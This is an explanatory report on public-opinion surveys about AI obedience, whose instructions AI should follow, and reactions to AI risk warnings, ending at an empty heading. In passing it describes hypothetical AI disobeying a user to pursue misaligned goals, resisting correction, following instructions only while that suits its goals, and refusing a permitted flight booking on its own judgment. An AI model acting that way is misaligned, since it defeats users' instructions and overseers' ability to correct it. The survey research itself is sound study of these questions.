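# Public Attitudes Toward AI Obedience and the Reception of AI Risk Warnings

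## What do the surveys ask, and what do the terms mean?

Public opinion research on artificial intelligence (AI) includes two questions about control. One is whether people think an AI system should do what humans tell it to do. The other is whether they believe the scientists, companies and campaigners who warn that advanced systems may not obey.

A person's answer to the question about obedience need not settle their answer to the one about warnings. Someone can be quite sure that machines must obey without ever having wondered whether they will. The obedience question is about how machines ought to behave, and almost anybody can answer it immediately. The question about warnings calls for a prediction about machines that mostly do not exist yet, and most people who answer it have to rely on what others tell them.

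### The terms

Obedience means that an AI system does what a human tells it to do. Some surveys call it subservience. In *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2022) asked 1,232 American adults in late 2021 how far they agreed that "Robots/AIs should be subservient to humans." The statement doesn't specify which humans, what they want done, or what kind of machine. The survey's definition of "robots/AIs" included robots, problem-solving computer programs and virtual copies of human brains, present or future, so respondents may have pictured very different machines.

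Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what the relevant humans intend or value. It overlaps with obedience, but the two can differ even in ordinary cases. Suppose an AI assistant handles a man's email and bank account. He tells it to cancel a payment, and it disobeys by sending the money anyway. He then tells it to write to an elderly neighbour, pose as her bank and ask for her password. It obeys, and she loses her savings. Most people would presumably say the assistant would have behaved better by disobeying the second instruction.

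The payment might have gone through because of an ordinary fault, such as a misread message. The cause might also be misaligned goals, which are goals an AI system pursues that its makers or users did not intend. For example, an assistant rewarded in training for completing payments might treat the instruction to cancel as an obstacle. Specialists worry more about misaligned goals than about ordinary faults, partly because a system with misaligned goals could follow instructions for a long time while that served its goals.

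Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. This is a much larger failure than a single ignored instruction, after which the owner may still be able to close the account. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A risk warning is a public statement that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. It need not mention disobedience, and a person may accept it while thinking only of criminals who use obedient AI.

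Three more terms describe how people think of AI. The tool view is that AI systems have no goals of their own and that people can switch them off if they misbehave. The agent view is that advanced systems may pursue goals of their own and resist correction. Mind perception is how much people attribute thinking, feeling or intention to an AI system.

### The kinds of evidence

In a random-sample poll, every member of the population has a known chance of selection. Such a poll can show, with a calculable error, what share of a country would give a particular answer to a question in a given week, but not why people gave that answer or whether they had thought about the matter before being asked. Few AI opinion studies use random samples. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, drew on a database of AI opinion studies from 2014 to 2023. Of the 112 studies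 for which they report the sampling method, 18% used random samples, 39% recruited people online and used quotas or weights to make the sample resemble the population, and 43% recruited online without such adjustments.

The online studies mostly depend on opt-in panels, which are pools of people who have signed up to take surveys. Panels are quick and cheap. Researchers can set quotas to get the right number of women or people over 55, but the older people who join a panel may think differently from those who never would. PBS's *your guide to understanding polls* gives this self-selection as the main weakness of opt-in polls. Some respondents also answer carelessly or dishonestly. Dreksler and colleagues report that Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, found that 4 to 7% of respondents from opt-in sources gave bogus answers, which leaned systematically positive.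 When an opt-in poll finds that 5% of people hold some startling view about AI, bogus answers may account for the entire 5%.

Most poll questions are prompted, meaning they name a danger and ask for a view of it. An unprompted question asks people to name dangers themselves, usually in their own words. Eileen Yam, who directs science and society research at Pew, discussed an example on the podcast 80,000 Hours. In a Pew survey of American adults, 57% rated the risks of AI to society as high or very high. When asked to explain, 27% of that group wrote about the erosion of human abilities and connections, 18% about inaccurate information and 17% about loss of control. The 17% who wrote about loss of control amount to about one in ten American adults. That is a fair estimate of how many people readily think of loss of control as a danger of AI, but a poor estimate of how many would call it a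 danger if asked directly, since someone who writes about the erosion of human abilities may also fear loss of control.

Survey experiments can show cause and effect, which ordinary polls cannot. Researchers randomly assign respondents to different texts or wordings, so any difference in the answers beyond chance must come from the text. In 2018, Zhang and Dafoe varied whether a question referred to AI, robots or both, and asked which applications used the technology. According to Dreksler and colleagues, the choice of term made little difference. In an experiment on risk warnings, one group reads a warning and another reads something neutral. But everyone in the first group has to read the warning, which is not how news reaches people, and answers collected minutes later cannot show whether the effect lasts.

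Interviews and focus groups are better for finding out what people mean. A fixed questionnaire is limited to the questions its author thought worth asking, while an interviewer can follow the respondent's train of thought and learn, for example, that "control" meant control over personal data. Citizens' assemblies add expert briefings and discussion, so they show what people might think after learning more. One American assembly on high-risk AI had 40 members, and groups that small cannot yield national percentages. Dreksler and colleagues found few interview or focus-group studies of AI in general, as opposed to AI in hospitals, schools or cars, but they did not search for such studies systematically.

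In the same database, 88% of survey questions were about what people think, 7% about what they do and 4% about what they feel. What people think and what they do can differ greatly. For example, Pauketat and colleagues found that the Americans they surveyed opposed the torture of sentient AIs (those able to have good and bad experiences) but showed little willingness to join a demonstration against the mistreatment of such AIs.

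### Where the answers go wrong

Many questions about obedience and risk ask people whether they agree with a statement. Some respondents tend to agree regardless of what the statement says, which psychologists call acquiescence bias. Pauketat and colleagues raise this possibility for their own results, but are partly reassured that respondents also endorsed less kind statements, such as the one on subservience and those describing AI as a threat. This suggests that people weren't merely trying to sound nice, but it is much weaker evidence against acquiescence, because people who habitually agree would agree with the unkind statements too. The considerable variation in agreement across items is stronger evidence against it. About 75% agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect, but only 48% agreed that they belong in the "moral circle". Acquiescence therefore cannot explain all the results, though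 it may well have raised the figure for subservience. A reversed item, saying that AI systems should be free to refuse human orders, would help show by how much.

Agreement figures also depend on how a survey treats people without an opinion. On the subservience item, 14% chose "No opinion", and the AIMS researchers exclude those answers when they calculate agreement. The published figure of about 80% agreement is therefore about 69% of all respondents. For their combined scores, the researchers instead count "No opinion" as the midpoint of the scale. In the database that Dreksler and colleagues used, only 11% of questions had an "I don't know" option. On the rest, people without an opinion had to give an answer anyway or skip the question.

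Many people have no settled view of AI because it has had low salience, meaning that most people have heard of it but few have it on their minds. Yam told 80,000 Hours that 95% of American adults had heard at least a little about AI. Yet when Pew asked whether AI would harm or benefit them personally, 43% said harm, 24% said benefit and 33% were not sure. She compares the last group to undecided voters, whose views events could still change. Low salience also limits the terms surveys can use. Pew avoids terms like "algorithmic bias", and Yam doubts that even "AI recognises patterns in data" would be clear to a retired aunt who has not used a computer at work for a decade. Such respondents would probably find "misaligned goals" no clearer.

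When people have no settled view, their answers can depend on how a question is asked. In the 2021 AIMS survey, Americans split between yes, no and not sure when asked whether AIs could ever be sentient. When asked how likely this was within 100 years, most thought it likely. When asked how many years it would take, most of those who did not rule it out said 20 or fewer. The same respondents can therefore seem undecided or seem to expect sentient AI fairly soon, depending on the question.

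Questions written by campaign groups deserve particular care, because a group that pays for a poll can choose the wording, the order of the questions and which results to publish. In a hypothetical case, one group might ask "Should companies be allowed to build machines they cannot control?" and another "Should the government hold back research that could cure diseases?" about the same bill. Dreksler and colleagues cite evidence of funders' influence mainly from medicine, where industry funding is associated with conclusions that favour industry. They also warn that pollsters can bias a question unintentionally, and that people often quote a result without mentioning the arguments respondents had read beforehand.

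Selective quotation can mislead even when the survey question is fair. In a 2023 survey by Britain's Office for National Statistics, 43% of adults thought AI's risks and benefits were equal, 28% thought it had more risks than benefits, and 14% thought it had more benefits than risks. Quoting only the last two figures would correctly show that pessimists were twice as common as optimists, but would leave out the largest group.

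### The margin of error

One source of error has an exact formula. A poll questions some people and not others, and another draw would have given a slightly different result. Kennedy and Atske (2026), in *How precise are polls really?*, describe the margin of error as the range within which the true answer likely falls. For a percentage *p*, written as a fraction, from a random sample of *n* people, the usual 95% margin is:

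margin = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

With 1,000 respondents and an answer of 50%, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 1,000), or about 3.1 percentage points either way. If a pollster drew many such samples and calculated the range each time, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true figure. The margin is larger for subgroups, such as 6.2 points for 250 young adults within that poll.

Weighting also widens the margin of error, because a sample in which some answers count for more than others carries less information than an equally weighted sample of the same size. Pollsters express this loss as a design effect and divide the sample size by it. Langer Research's *MoE Machine*, an online calculator from an American polling firm, gives the example of 1,000 respondents with a design effect of 1.5, which reduces the effective sample to 667 and makes the margin 3.8 points.

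Claims that opinion has shifted rest on a comparison of two polls, and both contribute error. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Instructions for Applying Statistical Testing to ACS 5-Year Data* gives the rule for two separate samples: square the two standard errors, add them and take the square root. For percentages *p₁* and *p₂* from samples of *n₁* and *n₂* people, the 95% margin on the difference is:

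margin of the difference = 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁) / n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) / n₂ )

For two polls of 1,000 people with answers near 50%, the margin of error on the difference between them is 4.4 points, so a rise from 50% to 53% could easily be chance. The same method works across years and surveys, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *ACS 2006 Statistical Testing*, though that document uses a looser standard of 90% confidence (1.645 in place of 1.96).

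The margin of error formulas assume random samples and measure only the error that comes from chance in who is sampled. They don't account for leading questions or for people the pollster could never have reached. In Undark's *In Fallout Over Polls, ‘Margin of Error’ Gets New Scrutiny* (2020), Courtney Kennedy, then Pew's director of survey research, called the margin of error a "fatally flawed metric". Most AI polls use opt-in panels, which are not random samples, so the margins they report have no strict justification.

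### One questionnaire, two samples

*Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes Compared to a Nationally Representative Sample* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports a test of how much the choice of panel matters for questions about AI. In November and December 2024, the AIMS researchers gave the survey to 1,099 American adults recruited through the polling company Ipsos and other panels, a sample meant to match the census on age, sex, region, ethnicity, education and income. They also gave it to 1,510 adults from Prolific, a website through which many academics recruit participants, using its "Representative Sample" setting.

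The answers differed significantly on 82% of the items. Support for a global ban on developing sentient AI was 66% in the Ipsos sample and 57% in the Prolific sample. The people differed as well:

| | Ipsos and other panels | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| Support a ban on sentient AI | 66% | 57% |
| Perceived threat from AI (1 to 7) | 4.72 | 4.47 |
| Have had a conversation with a robot or AI | 29% | 64% |
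| Bachelor's degree or higher | 39% | 51% |
| No religion, agnostic or atheist | 22% | 36% |
| Believe sentient AI already exists | 17% | 11% |

After weighting, the effective samples were 1,023 and 1,269, so the margin of error for the difference is about 4 points. The nine-point gap is well outside that margin. The 82% figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because samples of this size make even small differences statistically significant. On perceived threat, for example, the gap is a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale.

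Reweighting the Prolific answers to match the country's education, politics and experience with AI would do little to close the gaps between the two samples. Pauketat and colleagues estimated that such characteristics could explain about 4% of the gap in moral concern about AI. Based on the same characteristics, the Prolific sample should have perceived more threat from AI than the other sample, but it perceived less. People who take surveys on Prolific differ from the rest in some other way that the researchers did not measure.

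The Ipsos sample is an imperfect benchmark for Prolific, since it also came from online panels and matched the population only on the characteristics that the researchers chose. It is still the closer match of the two, so a study that relies on Prolific probably understates how threatening Americans find AI. Experiments are less affected because they compare groups within one sample, but the same researchers point out that a message that persuades Prolific users might do less well with the general public.

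Nearly all of the evidence comes from a few rich countries. Dreksler and colleagues concentrated on North America and Europe, chiefly the United States and Britain, and the studies in their database mostly sampled American adults. Some of this imbalance arises because the database's creators collected only English-language questions, but some reflects a real shortage of surveys in the Global South, which they describe as starkly underrepresented. This matters because people in China and India are often more optimistic about AI than Americans and Britons.

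## Do most people think AI should obey humans?

Most Americans who have an opinion think AI should obey humans. Pauketat and colleagues report that 80% of those with an opinion in the 2021 AIMS survey agreed that "Robots/AIs should be subservient to humans". Few other surveys include such a direct question.

AIMS is a repeated survey by the Sentience Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, and most of its questions are about whether machines deserve moral concern. Only one item is about subservience, in a section on social relations between AIs and people. It was inspired by computer scientist Joanna Bryson's 2010 treatise on robots as slaves. Pauketat and colleagues were therefore asking about the place of machines in society more than about whether a chatbot should follow a particular instruction.

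The 80% figure combines different strengths of agreement, which matters more than its sampling error. Respondents with an opinion chose from six answers between "Strongly disagree" and "Strongly agree", and everyone who chose "Somewhat agree" or higher counts as agreeing. The 80% therefore includes both people who would never let a machine refuse an order and people who lean towards obedience but can think of exceptions. Among all respondents, including those with no opinion, a large majority still agreed (about 69%, against 17% who disagreed). After weighting and excluding people with no opinion, the margin of error would be just under three points for a random sample.

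A supplementary AIMS survey in 2023 gives some idea of how much the habit of agreeing with survey statements may have added, because it included a reversed statement on another subject. According to *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), 71% agreed that they supported government regulation to slow down AI development, and 37% agreed that they opposed it. Those figures should total about 100% but total 108%, and splitting the surplus evenly would take about four points off each. If the subservience item had the same problem, its 80% would fall to about 76%, though this is a rough guess because the subjects are so different.

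Another bias probably works in the opposite direction. The sections appeared in random order, so about half the respondents reached the subservience item after some three dozen questions on the minds and moral treatment of AIs, including one on whether torturing them is wrong. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* acknowledges that a survey on this subject may suggest that its creators take it seriously, and that respondents may then give the answers they think acceptable. Someone who has just considered whether torturing AIs is wrong might hesitate to call for their subservience, so the same item might get more agreement in a survey on an unrelated subject.

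The figure is also nearly five years old and predates the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Pauketat and colleagues repeated the survey with 1,169 adults in April and May 2023 and found a statistically significant change in only nine of 93 comparisons. The changes they describe include people seeing AI as more of a threat and as having more of a mind, but they don't mention a change in support for subservience. A large shift is therefore unlikely, although a change of three or four percentage points would have been hard to tell from chance. They ran the survey again in late 2024, and *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) mentions another wave in 2025. Until someone reports a newer value, it is safest to treat the 80% as a figure for 2021.

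### Subservience and respect

The people who wanted AI to be subservient were not, on the whole, indifferent to how humans treat it. These are some of the 2021 results:

| Statement | Agreement among those with an opinion | Estimated agreement among everyone asked |
|---|---|---|
| Sentient AIs deserve protection from people who enjoy hurting them | 82% | 67% |
| AIs should be subservient to humans | 80% | 69% |
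| Sentient AIs deserve respect | 75% | 62% |
| Physically damaging sentient AIs without their consent is wrong | 68% | 56% |
| Sentient AIs should have welfare standards | 59% | 48% |
| Sentient AIs should have legal rights | 37% | 30% |

The estimates in the last column are approximate because they use the average share of "No opinion" answers in each group of questions, but they are good enough to show that some people must have wanted both subservience and respect. If 69% agreed with one statement and 62% with the other, at least 31% agreed with both, and the true share is probably a good deal higher. By contrast, the 69% who wanted subservience and the 30% who supported legal rights could in principle be entirely different people.

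Wanting both subservience and respect isn't necessarily contradictory. An army officer should treat a private with respect, and the private still has to follow orders. The subservience item is also about "robots/AIs", while the respect item is about "sentient robots/AIs", so a respondent could picture a robot vacuum cleaner for the first and a machine that can suffer for the second. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* reports that in 2023, agreement differed by 3 to 19 points between statements with and without the word "sentient". The researchers did not ask whether *sentient* AIs should be subservient, but agreement would probably have been lower if they had.

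The two attitudes do conflict over consent. Suppose a mine owner orders a sentient robot into a tunnel that is likely to crush it, and the robot refuses. The owner has to accept the refusal if damaging the robot without its consent is wrong, but the robot has to obey if it should be subservient. By the same calculation as before, at least a quarter of respondents agreed with both statements. Presumably they had never thought about a case where they would have to give one up.

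Fear may explain part of the support for subservience. In the 2021 data, people who found AI more threatening were also more likely to want it subservient. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that people may want to control AI because they fear for human society, the moral status of humans or human existence. This is plausible, but the correlation could also come from how the questions were asked. Both measures used statements to agree with, such as "Robots/AIs may be harmful to people in the USA" for threat, so people who tend to agree with any statement would score high on both. If fear does drive the wish for subservience, that wish may well be stronger now than in 2021. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, a poll released by Quinnipiac University in the US at the end of September 2026, reports that 73% were concerned about a potential threat from AI to human survival.

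After the 2023 wave, Pauketat and colleagues suggested that growing attention to the risks of AI might reduce moral concern for AI itself. Their evidence for this trade-off is thin. Perceived threat rose between 2021 and 2023, while support for protecting sentient AIs and agreement that they deserve respect fell, but both declines were small enough to be due to chance. Moral concern for particular kinds of AI tended to rise over the same period, and Pauketat writes that moral concern for AI welfare increased significantly.

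They also cite a link in the 2021 data between caution about AI development and lower concern for future AIs. But cautious people were predicting that AI welfare would be a less important issue in an imagined future and that advocacy for it would be less necessary, which doesn't necessarily mean they cared less. Pauketat and colleagues found no correlation between caution and the moral consideration people gave to sentient AIs. The comparison of panels from 2024 also fits poorly with a trade-off, since the Ipsos respondents both felt more threatened by AI and showed more moral concern for it than the Prolific respondents. A trade-off could still exist in particular people, or appear only when fear becomes much stronger, but so far the two attitudes have coexisted quite easily.

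### Three meanings of "AI should obey"

"AI should obey" can mean several things, and someone who accepts one of them may reject another. A hospital might, for example, use an AI system to manage its waiting list for operations.

- Humans should outrank AI. No nurse should have to take orders from the system, and the interests of patients come before any interests it might have.
- Humans should make the important decisions. A surgeon, and not the system, decides who has an operation first.
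- An AI should do what its user says. If a patient tells the system to move him to the top of the list, it does so.

The last of these claims can undermine the one before it, because if patients can tell the AI to move them up the list, the surgeon no longer decides. American surveys give good support to the claims about rank and important decisions, but very little to the claim that an AI should do whatever its user says.

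The AIMS item fits the claim about rank best, because "subservient" describes a lower position and the statement mentions neither decisions nor users. The limited support for legal rights also supports that claim. Work is a more practical test than either, since many people know what it is like to have a boss. In a Quinnipiac poll reported in Qazinform's *15% of Americans would work for an AI boss, new study*, 80% of Americans were unwilling to have a job in which an AI program supervised them directly and assigned their tasks and schedules. Some of them may simply have expected a program to manage badly, so the result does not prove that they object to its rank. But it does show that the preference for humans on top extends beyond sentient robots to a fairly ordinary situation.

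The evidence that people want humans to make the important decisions is newer and more detailed. The National AI Opinion Monitor, led by researchers at Rutgers University in New Jersey, surveyed 5,154 American adults online between July 5 and August 1, 2026. The sample was not random, but the researchers used quotas and weighted the answers to match the population on characteristics such as age, education, region and internet use. They asked about hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for a medical procedure. According to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision in these cases without human supervision. More would let it assist a human who makes the final decision (34% for hiring and 26% for parole). Between 45% and 54%, depending on the decision, said that AI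 should not be used at all.

About half of the respondents would therefore not be satisfied with a human having the final say, or with an AI that obeys. If a bank tells an AI to decide on loans, the AI is obeying the bank when it turns down an applicant. These respondents object to the bank giving AI that job. So a survey on obedience and a survey on human decision-making can't replace each other, even though both seem to be about control.

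Unfamiliarity with AI is not a good explanation for these answers. In the same survey, 72% had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024, and 27% used AI every day. Daily users were about as likely to be worried about AI as everyone else (48% against 50%). Rutgers University does not report whether daily users were more willing to let AI decide, which would be a better test. The answers also don't seem to rest on much technical knowledge. When the researchers asked people whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, the average score was 48%, about what people would get by guessing if they all had to choose. Daily users averaged 49%, although 82% of them said they understood the basics. People probably answered the questions on hiring and parole based on their views about who should judge other people, and those views can be reasonable without any knowledge of how AI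 works.

Support for AI also depends on the stakes of the task. Florance's *Survey Reveals Concerns and Adoption Trends Around AI’s Rising Influence* reports that in the project's first wave, in October and November 2024, 48% of Americans supported AI for household chores, while 57% disapproved of it performing surgery and 53% disapproved of it driving vehicles. A surgical robot could be as obedient as one that folds laundry, but it can do far more damage when something goes wrong.

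Doubts about AI's competence must account for some of the resistance. In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), only 22% of Americans thought that generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, can make the right decisions without human supervision. But these doubts don't seem to be the only reason people want a human involved. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked people to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Only 3% would rely on the AI alone, while 14% would rely on a human alone and 81% preferred a combination.

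The 81% don't necessarily want humans to have authority over AI. A patient may reasonably think that two readers catch more mistakes than one, and so want both for the sake of accuracy. The question also doesn't specify who decides when the AI and the human disagree. The 14% are easier to interpret, since they would choose the less accurate reader, although a few may not have believed the premise. They are a much smaller group than the half of the Rutgers respondents who wanted no AI at all in decisions such as hiring. The assurance of accuracy probably explains part of the gap. The type of decision may also matter, because a scan either shows a tumour or doesn't, whereas it is much less clear what it would mean for an AI to be "more accurate" about who deserves parole.

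The AIMS item gives little support to the claim that an AI should do what its user says, because the item refers to humans in general. An AI that refuses one person's request because another person has forbidden it is still subservient to humans. When pollsters name a harmful request, most people do not want AI to comply. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), an April survey of 1,082 adult citizens, 76% were against AI providing instructions for making weapons and 7% were in favour.

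The weapons result is evidence against public support for unconditional obedience to the user, but not against support for obedience in ordinary matters. For example, hardly anyone would want an assistant to argue when asked to set an alarm.

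## Whose instructions should AI follow, and when may it refuse?

Different people often want different things from the same AI system. A travel assistant's developer may want it to recommend hotels that pay commission, while the user wants the cheapest room and the hotel's neighbors would prefer that he stay elsewhere. The assistant can't obey all of them, so someone who thinks AI should obey humans still has to decide whose instructions it should follow.

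### The company, the user or society

Landgrebe, Barnes and Hobbhahn (2023), in *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target*, asked 1,000 Americans which instructions a very capable AI should follow. A reflection mechanism is a procedure for arriving at better values, such as long thought or wide consultation. The researchers wanted to know whether ordinary people would accept one in place of somebody's current values. They recruited participants online, paid them about $10 an hour and ran the survey before the release of ChatGPT.

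The survey described three machines: a personal assistant, a government adviser and a robot employee. Someone might ask the assistant whether an abortion is morally acceptable, or tell it to buy furniture with their credit card. The adviser might draft a housing bill, and the robot might design a suspension bridge. All three were smarter than people, understood emotions well and were "neither good nor evil", only very good at carrying out the intent of their instructions. The researchers offered five possible instructions, listed here from most to least popular:

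- Think about many possible outcomes and do what the AI believes is best for society.
- Ask a wide range of people what they prefer.
- Do what the AI believes its users would do if they had a very long time to think.
- Follow solely the values of the people using the AI.
- Follow whatever the company that made the AI wants.

The second and third were about equally popular, according to *Aligned with who?*, an online forum post summarizing the survey. The researchers asked how such an AI should work and how much people would trust it, and the company did especially badly on trust. Users' own values did well for the assistant and the robot but not for the government adviser. This makes sense, because a shopper's values affect mainly the shopper, while a minister who uses an AI to draft laws would impose their values on everyone else.

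Landgrebe and colleagues needed five attempts to write descriptions of the AI that people understood. They checked by asking participants for examples of things the AI could and could not do. In the first four trial runs, the answers showed that participants had pictured something else. Polls that describe advanced AI in a single sentence probably have the same problem without anyone noticing.

In the AIMS survey, 80% of Americans with an opinion said that AI should be subservient to humans. That is hard to reconcile with the popularity of the top option, an AI that does what it believes is best for society. Such an AI has more freedom than one that follows its user's values. For example, it might refuse to book a user's holiday flight because it decides that the emissions outweigh the benefit of the trip.

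Wording probably explains part of this. Hardly anyone opposes the best outcome for society, but an AI that follows *solely* its users' values sounds selfish, and one that follows *whatever* the company wants sounds mercenary. The company option might have drawn more support if it had mentioned safety rules written by the company's engineers.

The descriptions also removed one of the main reasons for wanting obedience, because participants had to assume that the AI was highly intelligent and reliably carried out the intent of its instructions. Someone who would tightly restrict a real AI could reasonably give this one more freedom. Strictly speaking, this AI is also still obeying, since a human has told it to look for the best outcome.

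People may also expect a wise AI to agree with them. Landgrebe and colleagues compare this to religious people of different denominations, who could all accept God's ruling in a moral dispute because each expects God to take their side. *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target: A Survey* (2022), an earlier survey of about 1,000 American workers, found that participants disagreed strongly about abortion but generally favoured society settling policy through some form of reflection. *Aligned with who?* reports that participants in the group's earlier work expected each of seven procedures, including democracy, debates between experts and thinking for a long time, to arrive at the view they already held.

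That expectation does not fully explain the support. When asked to assume that a procedure would go against them on abortion, participants still agreed on average that it would produce good policy, except when the procedure was agreement among friends and family. But they did not, on average, agree that the procedures would produce good policy when smart, benevolent AIs made the decisions in place of humans.

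That last result is hard to reconcile with the later enthusiasm for an AI that works out what is best for society. *Aligned with who?* suggests that the results may differ because the earlier question described a world in which AIs made the decisions, or that the difference may be mostly noise. The first explanation seems better because it fits the Rutgers finding that few Americans would let AI make the final decision on matters such as hiring. People may be happy for an AI to consider everybody's interests as long as humans have given it a limited job.

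A survey could test this by making the options conflict. For example, it could ask whether the assistant should book the flight after concluding that the trip would do slightly more harm than good. It could also let respondents choose that the AI should follow rules set by an elected government, an option the 2023 list left out. Democracy was the clear favourite among the seven procedures in the earlier surveys.

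### Asking the public about a company's rules

In practice, companies decide how their AI systems behave, and a few have asked the public for help. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, did this with the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project. In Collective Constitutional AI, published in 2024, about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot, and the researchers trained a model on the result. However, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) note in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* that the project included only US citizens.

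OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a longer set of rules called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) says it defines how the company wants its models to behave. The Spec ranks instructions in a chain of command, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz sets out in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. OpenAI's own rules come first, then instructions from developers who build products on the model, and then instructions from users.

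This may conflict less than it seems to with the findings of Landgrebe and colleagues, whose participants put the company last. OpenAI's top-level rules include bans on illegal activity and targeted political manipulation, and many people would want those bans whoever wrote them. Participants rejected something much broader, an AI that does whatever its maker wants.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares the Spec with the views of about 1,000 English readers in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Each person reviewed between five and 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree about the ideal answer. Every prompt came with four possible responses, one from OpenAI's GPT-4o and three written by AI to cover a range of realistic opinions. Participants ranked the four and explained why, without reading the Spec itself.

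OpenAI then had another AI model, the Model Spec Ranker, read the Spec and rank the same responses according to its rules. On average, people agreed with the ranker about 80% of the time. OpenAI's remarks on "pairwise preferences" suggest that this figure refers to pairs of responses. If so, a participant and the ranker typically agreed on nearly five of the six pairs that can be formed from four responses. A random ranking would agree with the participant on three, on average.

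Agreement was high on honesty, expressing uncertainty, fairness and objectivity. People and the ranker differed most on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% is an imperfect measure of how far people agree with the rules. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranker's earlier training included data related to human preferences, and that this probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. The ranker might therefore have ranked responses much as people do even if the Spec had said very little. Running it again without the Spec would be a simple check. If agreement fell only from 80% to 75%, the ranker's training would explain most of the agreement.

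OpenAI tried two methods of turning disagreements into new rules. In one, an AI model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed changes to the Spec and kept those that brought the ranker's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the answers and proposed changes, and an AI model judged whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, such as that people would want a chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. But a researcher can read only so many answers, so this method would be hard to use with a much larger group. OpenAI didn't show participants the final proposals, so nobody knows whether they would have recognised their views in them.

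OpenAI adopted some of the proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest. LLMBase's *OpenAI collective alignment Model Spec update survey input from 1,000 global participants* reports that one adopted change clarified which political discussion the rules allow. It also reports that many participants wanted more tailored political content, which OpenAI rejected because someone could use it to target large numbers of voters individually. Many also supported erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI deferred for more research and product work.

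Overruling participants can reasonably be defended because they judged one response at a time. OpenAI points out that someone who approves of erotica in a single conversation hasn't necessarily thought about children using the same product. A persuasive letter to one voter also looks harmless on its own, but ten million of them could do harm. Still, OpenAI chose the prompts, produced the responses, built the ranker and decided which requests to grant. It also says it is less likely to adopt changes at higher levels of the chain of command, so the public has the least influence over the rules that users can't override.

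The study is therefore better evidence of what people disagree with than of how well OpenAI's rules match public opinion. If OpenAI had been looking for a flattering result, it would have had little reason to report that participants wanted things it wouldn't give them. OpenAI also published the data, so outsiders can repeat the comparison with a different ranker. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company continues to invest in this kind of public feedback.

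### What people want from the answers

Much of what people want from AI concerns the quality of its answers more than who is in charge. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, surveyed 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans in March 2024, using opt-in panels with quotas. They asked "how important the following criteria are for you when choosing AI-enabled services", on a scale from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very important). These were the average scores:

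| Criterion | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and reliable results | 6.02 | 5.14 |
| Measures against illegal, dangerous or harmful content | 5.65 | 5.29 |
| Efforts to reduce bias and ensure fairness | 5.54 | 4.75 |
| Encouraging positive values and an aspirational view of society | 4.55 | 4.43 |

In both countries, shaping society's values came last, although it scored above the midpoint of 4. This need not contradict the American enthusiasm for an AI that pursues the best outcome for society, because an AI can take society's interests into account without trying to improve its users' values. Someone might want a government adviser to consider how a tax affects the poor, but not want a search assistant to slip in encouragement to be more generous.

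Americans gave higher scores than Germans on every item, and the gap on accuracy was still 0.82 points after the researchers accounted for differences such as age, gender and AI use. They suggest that Americans have clearer expectations because AI plays a larger part in American life. About 27% of the Germans said they never used AI applications, compared with 11% of the Americans. However, some of the gap could be due to differences between the survey panels. The American sample came from Prolific, whose members differ from other Americans in their attitudes to AI, and the German sample came from another company, Bilendi.

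People who valued free speech more rated safety measures as slightly more important, even though these measures stop an AI from producing some content. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that people may not think of AI output as equivalent to human speech. Some respondents may also give high ratings to anything that sounds worthwhile, but that can't fully explain the results, because support for free speech had no clear link with the rating for aspirational values.

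Another drawback of rating scales is that respondents can call everything important. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale avoided this by analysing answers people had written in their own words for PRISM, a dataset released in 2024 that includes a survey of 1,500 English-speaking online workers in 75 countries. The survey asked them to imagine instructing an AI how to behave and to write two to five sentences. The researchers sorted the answers by the values mentioned.

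Truthfulness was the most common request, appearing in 49% of answers, followed by friendliness and care (23%), usefulness (22%), politeness (22%), and protecting people from harm (21%). These figures are rough, because two people who sorted the same answers agreed only moderately (0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

Even the 49% wanted different things. Some wanted facts that expert groups agree on, some wanted to hear all sides and make up their own minds, and others wanted knowledge even if it was unpopular. A chatbot that sticks to the medical consensus on vaccines would satisfy people who trust experts and annoy those who think experts are hiding something, though both groups could say they want the truth.

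Only 5% asked for obedience. The AIMS result suggests more concern about obedience, but AIMS used a prompted question and PRISM an unprompted one. The PRISM question also asked for principles that the AI "will always try to follow", which already implies obedience, so participants had little reason to ask for it. Only three people asked for the opposite of obedience.

Many more people, 18%, said they did not want AI to be biased or to influence them. Some wanted it to "leave the decision to the human". This is similar to the preference for human decision-making in the Rutgers survey, but here people raised it unprompted.

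### Refusing a dangerous order

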